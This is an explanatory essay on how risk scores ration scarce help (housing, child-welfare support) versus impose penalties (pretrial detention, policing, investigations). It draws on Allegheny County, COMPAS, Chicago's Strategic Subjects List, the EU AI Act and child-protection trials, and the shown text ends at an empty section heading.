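# Risk scores that ration scarce help and risk scores that impose penalties

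## How a risk score becomes a decision

A risk score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to have a bad outcome. A statistical model may calculate it from official records, or a caseworker may add it up from the answers to a questionnaire. Judges see these scores when deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial. Child-protection agencies, hospitals and homelessness services use them to put long lists of people in order.

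Risk scores are calculated in much the same way everywhere, but their consequences for the person differ. Officials use a score punitively when it helps them choose who will bear a burden that the person would refuse, such as detention, investigation or surveillance. They use it allocatively when it helps them choose who will receive a limited good that people generally want. *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation* (Morgenstern and Roth, 2021) treats both as one kind of problem, in which someone distributes a good, such as a job or loan, or a bad, such as incarceration. The two look less alike to the people affected. In Los Angeles County, a model picks people out of large amounts of data, and a stranger then phones them to offer help. One woman got a call that sounded a lot like a scam, telling her she would receive $6,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Preventing homelessness a statistical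 art to predict and measure the unknown* (2025).

### From records to a number

Since August 2020, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has scored people who ask for housing help. The county has two programmes, permanent supportive housing and rapid rehousing, and far fewer places than applicants. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) explains how the current version works.

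The analysts used a data warehouse in which the county joins records of shelter stays, criminal charges, days in jail, medical and psychiatric care, child-welfare referrals and benefits. They took 18,008 assessments of 13,942 people, made from 2016 to the middle of 2024. For each assessment, they had the person's records as of that day and from the following twelve months. They fitted a model to the statistical relationship between the two, and the county uses it to predict the next twelve months for new applicants.

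The county cares about the harm people suffer without a home. No database records that harm directly, so the analysts chose recorded events, called proxy labels, to stand in for it. The four labels are an inpatient mental-health stay paid for by Medicaid (the US public health insurance for people on low incomes), four or more emergency-room visits, a booking into the county jail, and any use of a shelter or contact with a street outreach team. Under the last label, a person who spends the winter on friends' sofas does not count as homeless. A group's base rate is the share of its members who would have an outcome without intervention. Among these applicants, it ranges from 12% for the mental-health stay to 32% for homelessness.

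The choice of label matters a great deal. Until the latest update, the score was based on the first three events and left out homelessness. The county was rationing housing with a score that ranked a past applicant who later became homeless above one who did not only about 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. With homelessness added as the fourth label, the figure rose to 68%. Courts face a similar problem. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani point out in *Bias and Fairness* that a study of reoffending may use new arrests as its label when the aim is to predict new crimes. If the police watch some groups more closely than others, the label will carry that difference into the score.

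Helping people also distorts the data used to train the model. If the county houses a man with a long history of jail and shelter stays and he then has a quiet year, his file links that history to a good outcome. A model trained on many such files would give people with similar histories low risk scores. The analysts therefore trained only on applicants who received neither programme, so they could interpret the score as the risk a person runs if the county does not house them. But the county had housed people with high scores more often, so the remaining files included too few of them. To correct for this, the analysts gave more weight to unhoused applicants who had stood a good chance of a place. In the textbook form of the method, an unhoused applicant who had an 80% chance counts as five people. Judges' decisions leave a similar gap in the data, since nobody can observe what a detained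 defendant would have done on release.

Four models, one for each event, each give every applicant a score from 1 to 20. The county converts these scores into points, with half the total weight on homelessness, adds them up, and sorts the sums into a final score from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk.

### From a number to a waiting list

An applicant with a score of 10 still has to go through several steps to get housing. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) describe these steps for an earlier version of the score in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*. Staff first check which programmes an applicant qualifies for, based partly on chronic homelessness, disability and veteran status. A coordinator then puts eligible applicants on waiting lists. When a housing provider has an opening, it asks the county for a referral from the list, but by then some applicants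 are in hospital or jail, or staff can no longer reach them. Strict eligibility rules leave staff little room to move anyone up or down. Single people with a score of 10 and families with a score of 7 or more are the most likely to get a place.

The threshold is the score above which an institution selects people. Suppose 400 people apply for 100 flats, and a model estimates each applicant's probability of being homeless within the year if they get no flat.

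| Score | Applicants | Homeless within a year if not housed | Not homeless even if not housed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| All | 400 | 120 | 280 |

The base rate is 120 in 400, or 30%. The score is calibrated because 30 of the 100 people with a score of 30% have the outcome, and the other rows match their scores in the same way. A model that gave all 400 people a score of 30% would also be calibrated, but it would be no use for choosing among them.

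The office works down the list from the top until the flats run out, at the end of the second row. Of the 100 people it houses, 60 would otherwise have been homeless. The other 40 are false positives, people the office selects who would not have had the outcome. Further down the list are 60 false negatives, people the office does not select who do have the outcome. Precision is the share of selected people who would have had the outcome without a flat, here 60 of 100. Recall is the share the office selects out of everyone who would have had the outcome without a flat, here 60 of 120, or 50%.

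A model can produce false positives even when it is working correctly. A calibrated score of 70% implies that about 15 of the 50 people in the top row would avoid homelessness anyway, and there is no way to tell from the score which 15.

### The judge and the housing office

Now suppose the 400 are defendants and the outcome is a new arrest before trial. Judges in a number of US courts have a score for this, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from a project on pretrial reform, explains that the assessment turns nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record into points. It converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, and a flag for violence. Local officials agree in advance on a table that matches scores to release conditions, but the judge still decides.

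The U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024) requires federal judges to consider defendants individually and sets no number of people to detain. A judge who cannot simply release a defendant must look for the least restrictive conditions that would reasonably assure the defendant's return to court and other people's safety. The judge orders detention until trial only after a hearing, on finding that no conditions would do so. A finding of danger requires clear and convincing evidence, although for some serious charges the law presumes that no conditions will suffice unless the defendant rebuts the presumption.

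The law gives the judge no quota to fill, and detaining one defendant does not oblige the judge to release another, so the judge can detain all 400 or none. Jails do have a finite number of beds, though, and a full jail may well influence a judge. If the judge followed the score, using the figures in the table, detaining only the people at 70% would mean holding 50, of whom 15 would have had no new arrest, and releasing 85 who would be arrested again. Detaining everyone at 30% or above would mean holding 200, of whom 110 would have had no new arrest, and releasing only 30 who would be arrested again. Precision would fall from 70% to 45%, while recall would rise from 29% to 75%. Each step down the table reduces false negatives but adds false positives, so where to stop depends on how bad one thinks each kind of error is.

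The housing office does not have this choice because it has only 100 flats to fill. Its threshold is whatever score the hundredth person on the list has. If needier people apply next month, the threshold rises, and someone whose score would have got them a flat this month goes without.

The fixed number of flats also changes how precision and recall behave. If the office buys a better model that puts 70 of the 120 people into the top 100, up from 60, false positives drop from 40 to 30 and false negatives from 60 to 50. Precision rises to 70% and recall to 58%. The two always move together because both divide the same count of people by a fixed number, 100 flats for precision and 120 people for recall. Even a perfect ranking would leave 20 false negatives. Court and office also differ in the harm each error does and who bears it, since giving a flat to one applicant means another goes without.

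The office needs only the order of its scores to be right. If every figure in the first column were halved, the same 100 people would get flats. The judge has to decide whether a particular defendant is dangerous enough to hold, so the level of the score matters too. If only 25% of defendants with a score of 50% are in fact arrested again, a judge who trusts the score will jail people based on an inflated estimate of their risk, even if the order is perfect.

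Real programmes work like the invented office. In *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) describe a model they built to find tenants in Allegheny County who face eviction and are likely to become homeless. It picks 100 people a month because that is how many the county can help. About 2% of the tenants in the pool use homelessness services within a year, compared with an average of 20% of the model's top 100. Those 100 included 22% of all the tenants in the pool who went on to use the services. A ranking that approximated the county's existing first-come-first-served queue was also tested, and 3% of the tenants it picked used them.

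The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that 58% of people with a housing score of 10 were homeless within the year if the county did not house them, compared with a base rate of 32%. Recall was only 16%, meaning that 16% of the people who became homeless had a score of 10. Much of this is due to scarcity, since even a perfect ranking could place at most about a third of the people who become homeless in the top tenth of applicants.

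The same limit applies to designers who want to set the threshold on ethical grounds. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) tested a method for choosing thresholds on three datasets, with different weights on ethical aims and a cap on how many people the programme could reach. The cap determined the threshold in 73% to 90% of the configurations, and the weights mattered only within the narrow range the cap allowed.

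### The COMPAS dispute

Error rates became the centre of the debate about fair scores in 2016, in an argument over COMPAS, a Northpointe product that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May of that year, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years, and counted any score of 5 or more as higher risk. The false positive rate, the share of defendants with no new arrest who had a higher-risk score, was 45% for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among defendants who were arrested again, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants.

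Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the same data and found the score well calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were arrested again at about the same rate. She traced the unequal error rates to unequal base rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white. ProPublica's figures and her finding could therefore both be correct, and mathematicians soon proved that calibration and equal error rates conflict in nearly every real case. The base rates were also unreliable. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the data had raised the overall two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though correcting it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates.

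Some of the same people then helped bring the terms of this dispute to social services. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2018) examined the scoring of calls to child-protection agencies. One of its co-authors, Rhema Vaithianathan, also led the development of the Allegheny housing score. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) adapted fairness measures from machine learning to housing. Its example was Los Angeles County, which had more than 69,000 homeless people and about 30,000 permanent housing units.

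The term "false positive" may not fit both settings equally well. In a bail court, a false positive may be someone jailed who would have stayed out of trouble, while in a housing office it is someone given a flat who would have managed without one. The evidence behind a score may also deserve different treatment in the two places. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that when an unjust social arrangement has raised someone's risk, officials should hesitate to punish them because of that risk but have all the more reason to offer support.

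What separates rationing help from imposing a penalty? A child-protection visit is hard to classify, because a family may get a caseworker's help from it or lose a child. When the number of places is fixed, who is harmed by an error, and which comparison between groups is fair? A risk score may also entirely leave out a person's own moral claim to a flat or a donated liver, such as one based on the years they have waited.

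The score may also predict the wrong thing. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's human services, says in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention* that tenants at very high risk probably need more than money. If so, ranking tenants by danger gives a different list from ranking them by how much a rent payment would help. Should organ matching rank people by danger or by benefit, and should a homelessness service that struggles to measure vulnerability do the same? What objective should designers give an AI system that rations help?

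## What separates rationing help from imposing a penalty

Allocative use gives people a good they generally want, while punitive use imposes a burden they would refuse. Punitive use includes burdens other than criminal sentences, such as fraud investigations, even if the officials in charge do not think of them as punishment.

Both definitions depend on what a person would want. There are three other plausible ways to draw the line: whether selection expresses blame, whether the person may refuse, and whether selecting one person takes a place from another. All four criteria classify a flat as help and a prison sentence as a penalty, but they give different results in harder cases.

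| Selection for | Would the person want it? | Does it express blame? | May the person refuse? | Does it cost someone else a place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flat from a waiting list | Usually | No | Yes | Yes |
| A text message about a court date | Usually | No | Yes | No |
| Addiction treatment instead of jail | Sometimes | Partly | Only by going to jail | If places are limited |
| Quarantine | Rarely | No | No | No |
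| Detention before trial | No | Not officially | No | Not by law |
| Military service under a quota | Rarely | No | No | No, it spares someone |

Blame is a poor way to distinguish penalties from rationed help. A judge can detain a defendant before trial without finding them guilty, and a doctor can quarantine a traveller without accusing them of anything. Both people lose their freedom, but neither detention nor quarantine would count as a penalty if penalties had to express blame. Decisions about help can also express blame. A hospital that put heavy drinkers at the bottom of its liver transplant waiting list because it blamed them for their illness would be both rationing help and condemning people.

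Scarcity does not separate help from penalties. A burden can be limited in number, as when an army needs exactly 1,000 conscripts and drafting one person spares another. Help can be available to everyone, as when a court texts every defendant a reminder of their court date at almost no cost.

The person's own wishes matter more, partly because they limit which standards of fairness make sense. Economists call a distribution envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Morgenstern and Roth point out that this standard doesn't work for incarceration, because prisoners will always prefer to be free. Unless it drew lots, a court could meet the standard only by jailing everybody or nobody. However, officials can only guess what a particular person wants. Most homeless people want a flat, but someone may have good reason to turn down one that is two hours from their children.

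Letting people refuse avoids the guesswork, provided they lose nothing they already had by refusing. A defendant choosing between treatment and jail does not have that kind of choice. Selecting the wrong person usually wastes a phone call and some staff time if that person can freely refuse, but may deprive them of their liberty if they can't. The right to refuse does not help someone the office never calls, whose complaint depends on scarcity, so each test covers something the others miss. A child-protection visit is hard to classify under any of them.

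### Desert, and evidence about other people

Blame still matters to punishment, because people generally think that punishment has to be deserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, following the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, explains that a person deserves a certain treatment because of some fact about that person. For a prison sentence, the fact is a crime the person committed. A predicted crime cannot be that fact, since the person has not committed it and may never do so.

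Feinberg also distinguished two kinds of justice in a 1974 paper. Noncomparative justice concerns what a person is due based on facts about that person alone. If someone has promised John a whole pie, John is due the pie, even if others are hungry. Comparative justice concerns what a person is due in relation to others. If several people have a claim to the pie, John's share depends on how many they are and on the rule for sharing it.

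Punishing the innocent is a noncomparative wrong. A court that jailed innocent people of every race at the same rate would treat the groups equally but still wrong each innocent person it jailed. The housing office's problem is mostly comparative. With 100 flats and 400 applicants, it has to compare each applicant with the other 399 to decide who should get a flat.

The division is not perfect. A burglar who gets twice the sentence of another with the same record and crime has a comparative complaint. And if a society owes everyone a decent minimum, an applicant without a home has a noncomparative complaint against the city before the office ranks anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls principles of this kind sufficiency principles, and notes that they need something added when there is too little to bring everyone up to the minimum. One option is to bring as many people as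 possible up to it. Another is to make the total shortfall as small as possible, which can favour different applicants.

Feinberg's distinction also helps to explain an old objection to penalising people on statistical evidence. Suppose 1,000 people are watching a concert for which the organisers sold only 100 tickets. The police stop one spectator at random. There is a 90% chance that he got in without paying, but most people would think it wrong to fine him on that basis. The figure describes the crowd, and he may be one of the 100 who paid. A defendant with a risk score of 70% is in a similar position. His own record went into the score, but the 70% comes from what other people with similar records later did.

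One reply is that all evidence is ultimately statistical. A jury believes an eyewitness because witnesses in such circumstances are usually right. Another is that detaining people to protect the public requires prediction, and any prediction about one person has to draw on information about others. Both are good replies to anyone who wants to ban scores from courts altogether. But a judge who relies on them can no longer claim that the defendant deserves to be detained, and so needs another justification for making him bear the burden of protecting everyone else, one that holds even if he would have harmed no one.

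When an office uses risk scores to allocate flats, an applicant it passes over might object that it relied on evidence about other people. Her score is low because most people with files like hers managed without help, but she may be one of those who will not. The same objection applies to penalties, but there it comes from the people selected, while people selected for a flat are unlikely to complain.

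### The argument for looser standards

Many people nonetheless feel that a score used to help need not be as good as a score used to jail. The argument goes like this:

1. Selection is a benefit.
2. Non-selection leaves nobody worse off.
3. Nobody is blamed.
4. So errors matter little, and designers can make do with weaker evidence and fewer safeguards.

Part of this argument is plainly right. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study of a police programme in Chicago, notes that false positives are less of a problem when the treatment is benign and cheap, but can become a huge one when it is invasive and harmful. But that point concerns only people an institution selects by mistake, and the argument must also account for the people the institution leaves out.

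Most offers of help, such as a letter offering a flat, do not blame anyone, at least on paper. What the score predicts can make this less clear. In Allegheny County, a booking into the county jail is one of the four events that the housing score predicts, so a high score can partly mean "likely to be jailed". That does little harm while only housing staff see the score, but if the police or a landlord saw it, they could easily read it as an accusation.

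An error can wrong someone even when nobody is blamed. A clerk who loses an application for a flat blames nobody, but the applicant still has a serious grievance. So does a healthy traveller whom a doctor quarantines by mistake. Blame makes some errors worse, but this step of the argument shows only that using risk scores to ration help avoids that one harm.

To refute the claim that selection is a benefit, one would need to show that selection harms some of the people selected, which is difficult. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, examine programmes such as job training and divide people into those whom the programme helps, those whom it harms and those for whom it changes nothing. Suppose that in a randomised trial 50% of trainees find work, against 40% of people without training. The course may have helped 10% and harmed nobody, or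 it may have helped 30% and harmed 20%, for instance by keeping them in a classroom when they would have found a job. The data fit both possibilities equally well, since nobody can observe the same person with and without the training. Kallus and Zhou call the assumption that nobody is harmed reasonable for many benefits, but they stress that the data cannot confirm it. The data can sometimes refute it. If an identifiable group of trainees, such as people with young children, found less work than similar people without training, the course must have harmed some of them.

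Whether non-selection leaves anyone worse off depends on the comparison. An applicant who does not get a flat may have lost nothing compared with having no programme, but she may have lost a home compared with the same programme under a better ranking. A single person who goes without because a place went to someone else would refute the claim that nobody is worse off. This loss is called displacement, and it happens in any programme with fewer places than applicants. The claim would also fail if a second agency used someone's low score to turn them away because the first had rated them as safe.

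### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

In 2013, the Chicago Police Department began using the Strategic Subjects List, which named people it considered likely to be involved in a shooting. *Predictive Policing Did Nothing to Prevent Violence in Chicago* (Morris, 2016) reports that the original idea was for social workers to reach these people before they got caught up in violence. The police also intended to use threats. Christopher Mallette, who ran a partner organisation called the Chicago Violence Reduction Strategy, spoke of "the carrot and the stick" in an interview quoted in a news report kept by the AI Incident Database. He said people on the list could get help but would face jail if they did not keep in line.

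The first version of the model estimated a person's risk of being killed. It used only two facts about each person with an arrest record: how many of their co-arrestees (people arrested with them) later became homicide victims, and how many of their co-arrestees' other co-arrestees did. Recent links counted for more. Each police district was supposed to get the 20 people with the highest scores in its area, plus anyone whose estimated risk was at least 500 times that of the general public. Headquarters staff then changed the list using intelligence and their own judgement. The final list, issued on 26 March 2013, had 426 names.

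Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts to find out what happened next. Headquarters had given them no specific instructions, and most simply told officers to contact the people on the list. The researchers also watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answer for crime in their areas. More than two-thirds of these did not mention the list. When senior officers did give advice, it included finding ways to detain people on the list for longer, instead of arresting them for minor offences. Only one district made a formal offer of help. There, the commander or a colleague visited people with someone from a non-profit organisation and told them they were at increased risk of being killed. The researchers could not find out whether anyone later received services.

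The police would not choose names at random, so the researchers built a comparison group from people with similar arrest histories and scores who were not on the list. Over the following year, people on the list were 39% more likely than the comparison group to have a recorded interaction with the police, but about as likely to be shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this figure is based on nine people from the list and five from the comparison group. The city's homicide count fell after the list came out, but it had already been falling, and the researchers found similar drops when they pretended the programme had started several months earlier.

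The police suggested that there were more arrests for shootings because officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, a list of likely victims had become a source of leads. The researchers found little sign that the list had provoked violence, although they had dates for only five of the nine shootings. More contact with officers did not explain the arrests either. The model could not distinguish people likely to be victims of violence from people likely to commit it. Later versions showed officers each person's risk factors to help them choose a suitable response.

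The comparison group in the RAND study still had somewhat lower scores than the people on the list, so the researchers had to adjust for the difference. They also could not tell whether this kind of programme cannot work or whether Chicago had barely tried it. The police disputed RAND's conclusion that the list had not reduced gun violence (Upturn, 2017). Whatever its exact effect on shootings, the list is hard to call a service, because the same score led to an offer of help in one district and to extra police attention in most of the others, and nobody on the list had applied. Anyone who assessed the list by its stated purpose would have missed this and concluded that a false positive was harmless.

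### Turning penal scores to supportive ends

Some critics of risk scores in criminal justice would rather use them to offer support. Barabas and colleagues put forward this view in 2018, and Kallus and Zhou summarise it as a call to focus the debate less on whom to detain and more on how to distribute help, such as services that prevent reoffending. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argued similarly in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the state should, where possible, respond to a high risk of crime with support instead of restraint. A score that reflects unequal policing would then at least direct resources to the people whom that policing had harmed most.

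Using risk scores to offer help is appealing when the help is real and people can decline it. If a defendant is likely to miss a court date because she has no car, a ride may be more useful than detention, and offering a ride to someone who doesn't need one does little harm. But help can also bring surveillance. An agency may collect records on everyone to find out who is struggling, and a caseworker who visits every week sees much of the client's life and may have to report some of it. Support that a judge orders as a condition of release adds to the burdens on the person released, because a missed appointment can then send someone to jail.

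Chicago's experience suggests some ways to tell a supportive use of risk scores from a penalty labeled as support. The service should exist before the list does, people should be able to turn it down without consequences, and the police should not be able to search the names. Even then, there will rarely be enough support for every high-risk defendant, so the agency, unlike the judge, will have to decide who goes without.

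### How the EU AI Act classes the two uses

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices outright, including social scoring and using only profiling or a personality assessment to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Profiling means the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Both bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*.

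The EU AI Act bans some AI systems and classes others as high-risk, which are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. *Annex III* lists both punitive and allocative uses as high-risk. It covers police systems that assess a person's risk of offending, if they do not rely solely on profiling, and police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim. It also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, and systems that set priorities for ambulances and emergency patients.

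In *Recital 58* of the EU AI Act, European legislators reasoned that people who apply for public assistance typically depend on it and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority that grants it. They therefore did not accept that systems used to help people deserve looser standards across the board. Applicants' dependence and vulnerability are a reason to worry about people whom a system wrongly turns away, whether or not anybody blames them.

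The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* come close to making scarcity the test for whether a system is high-risk. Systems that rank applicants for social housing or share out a limited number of home-care hours are high-risk. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is not high-risk, as long as nobody uses its results to prioritise or exclude people. On this reading, a model that chose whom to phone with an offer of help, when there was money for only some people, would probably be high-risk.

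Chicago's list would be hard to classify because the annex describes systems by their intended use, and in Chicago the intended and actual uses differed noticeably. The list would be high-risk as a police tool for finding likely victims, but it would be banned if the police intended to use it to predict, from profiling alone, who would commit a shooting.

The requirements for the systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which lists delays to the necessary technical standards among the reasons. The requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a European city can rank its housing applicants with a model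 that does not meet the Act's high-risk requirements, though other laws, including data protection law, still apply.

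## Child-protection visits as help and as investigation

In Allegheny County, a risk score can lead to a social worker visiting a family in two ways. If someone reports the family to the child-protection hotline, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) helps staff decide whether to investigate. If the family has a new baby, another model helps the county decide how much support to offer through a voluntary programme called Hello Baby. Both models use records of past child-protection cases, jail stays and homelessness to predict whether a court will remove a child from home. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the county's housing score, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, a social-work researcher, helped build both.

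### From a hotline call to an investigation

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the hotline worked before and after August 2016, when the county introduced the AFST. In Pennsylvania, the county must investigate any report that alleges abuse as state law defines it. For other reports, most of which allege neglect such as poor physical care or a parent's drug use, county screeners recommend whether to investigate. These discretionary reports made up 85% of all reports in the study, and the county investigated 44% of the discretionary reports.

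Before the AFST, screeners relied on their own judgement. They could look up a child's earlier stays in foster care or a parent's arrests, but the county gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and could not check whether they had looked. They also rarely heard what happened to the children afterwards, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

A screener now reads the allegation and the family's history, then runs the AFST. For each child in the home, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It uses the child's birth record and the family's past contact with child protection, the courts, the jail and other county services. The screener sees one number from 1 to 20, the highest score of any child in the home.

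At the extremes, the screener sees a notice instead of a number. If the score is 18 or more and the home has a child aged 16 or under, investigation is the default, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate. If the score is low and the home has no young children, the recommendation is not to investigate. The screener can override that recommendation without a supervisor's approval, so it is easier to investigate a low-scoring family than to leave a high-scoring one alone.

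The investigators who visit the home do not see the score. They have 60 days to talk to the family and people who know them, such as teachers, and decide whether the family needs monitoring or services, which may be voluntary or compulsory. If a child is in imminent danger, a court can order removal. In 9% of the discretionary reports that the county investigated, at least one child was removed in this way within three months.

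The county does not ask parents' permission before it scores them. A parent can refuse to let a caseworker in, but the county can then ask a court to order cooperation. Even a voluntary service is hard to decline when the caseworker offering it can recommend taking the children away.

### From a birth to an offer of help

A hotline model can only help children whom somebody reports. In half of Allegheny County's cases in which abuse or neglect killed or seriously injured a child, nobody had ever reported the family, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions*. Hello Baby, which the county launched in full in September 2020, starts with the birth rather than a report.

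Parents hear about the programme at the hospital or the doctor's office and receive a postcard that explains it. They can opt out of scoring by postcard, website or phone. If they don't opt out within two weeks, county analysts run the model, usually four to six weeks after the birth.

*Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built from the records of 52,520 children born between 2012 and 2015. The model predicts whether a court will remove a child before age three, which happened to about 18 in 1,000 of these children. It uses the birth record and the parents' and siblings' history with child protection, homelessness services and the justice system.

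The county divides families into three tiers by score. Everyone can call a helpline or text a volunteer with questions about their baby. Families in the middle tier get a visit from a neighbourhood family centre, which offers services such as parenting support and help with childcare costs. The county offers the top 5% a two-person team from Healthy Start, an outside organisation. The team can bring nappies, arrange a ride to the paediatrician, help prevent an eviction or find addiction treatment, and stay in touch until the child turns three.

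Healthy Start receives families' names without the scores. Hospitals also refer families, and parents can refer themselves, so being on the list does not show that the model picked a family. The county says it does not keep the scores, and it has pledged to use the model only for voluntary support and never in investigations. A family can turn down the visit or leave the programme at any time, and the county promises not to report anyone simply for saying no.

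Many families say no. Lery and Benatar (2026), in *Hello Baby*, studied the programme for the Urban Institute, a research organisation, and found that by 2023 outreach staff had reached 79% of the families in the top tier. Of those, 41% enrolled, and 36% of those who enrolled used further services, mainly case management and help with basic needs. This means that roughly 32 of every 100 top-tier families enrolled and 12 used further services. The county had hoped to enrol 30%. The programme has since grown, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2025) reports that the programme enrolled 1,830 high-risk families in the 2024–25 financial year.

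Accepting help carries a risk, because Healthy Start's staff are mandated reporters, whom the law obliges to report any maltreatment they notice. The county says that taking part will "possibly" make a report more likely. Reports go to child protection, where staff may use the AFST to help decide what happens next. The county's pledge covers the Hello Baby score but not what a visitor sees in the home. The county also expected about 40% of top-tier families to have an open child-protection case when the baby was born, so the department offering them support would already be monitoring them.

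### What the hotline scores changed

The best evidence on hotline scoring comes from a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports to the county. The county's model was much like the AFST and was also built by Vaithianathan and colleagues. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate, and they could see the score for only a random half of households.

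Grimon and Mills then looked at hospital records from across the state, which the model's developers did not have. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 13 visits per 100 children instead of 17. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. They also combined six kinds of hospital visit that research links to maltreatment into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, with a corresponding probability of about 5%. That difference is about a ninth of the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not. The trial's registration listed the six outcomes in advance but not the index, so the index result may deserve a little less weight. Hospital visits are also an indirect sign of maltreatment, since children who are safe at home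 get injured too.

The teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones, so following the score does not explain the result. But they investigated more of the children who later went to hospital and fewer of those who stayed healthy. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could think harder about the new allegation. Workers may also have considered whether another visit would make a difference, as 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year.

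In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) also found that workers rarely changed a decision to match a score. Transcripts of their discussions showed that they paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the model put too much weight on the past and had no information about the family's current situation.

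*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, that randomised whether supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records for 4,752 child-protection reports over 14 months. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for children at the highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment also fell, and there was no sign that racial disparities had widened.

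Fewer later reports may be good news, but some of the drop could result from the removals themselves, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that neighbours and teachers were worried about. In Colorado the score seems to have moved a fixed number of visits to children who needed them more. In Northampton it also led the county to separate more children from their parents. A parent would see a large difference between these two results, even if both protected children.

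Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 discretionary reports from before and after Allegheny County introduced the AFST, looking at the gap between reports involving black and white children. The county did not randomise its reports.

| Outcome | Gap before the AFST, in percentage points | Fall in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, all reports | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| Investigation, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
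| Removal of a child within three months | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The figure for removals is the least certain. It comes from a comparison with abuse reports, which the county always investigates, and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The overall gap in investigations narrowed sharply in the year the AFST arrived and then partly reopened, but it stayed smaller among high-scoring families. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the default rule for high scores accounted for much of the effect. Two of the three researchers built the AFST under contract to the county, and they disclose that they still work with the county and have interests in a data consultancy.

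How the racial gap closed matters as much as its size. The county missed fewer children, where a miss is a report it did not investigate although the child entered foster care within six months. The miss rate fell by 22% for white children and 11% for black children, which suggests that the high-score rule mostly added white families to the list for investigation. In a bail court, closing a racial gap by jailing more white defendants would not be an improvement. Whether it is one here depends on what an investigation does for a child. Among the highest-scoring families, the county also carried out more investigations that did not end in a removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that these probably do little harm, because the families may get useful services. That may be right, but it assumes that an investigation is a form of help, and their data cannot test this.

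The Colorado trial also found that teams unable to see the risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. The gap nearly vanished when teams could see the scores, but the trial included only 170 black children, so the true size of the effect is very uncertain.

Results from a single county may not carry over to others. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted scoring. These counties used scores during investigations, not at the hotline. The most common tool flags children whose predicted risk of another confirmed case within a year is above 50%, and a supervisor then reviews the file. After adoption, confirmed cases fell by about 1% overall,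 mostly among black, Hispanic and low-risk children, but rose among high-risk children, many of whom came from families on public assistance. Scoring did not make agencies less likely to confirm maltreatment again later, and its effects varied between counties.

### What Hello Baby changed

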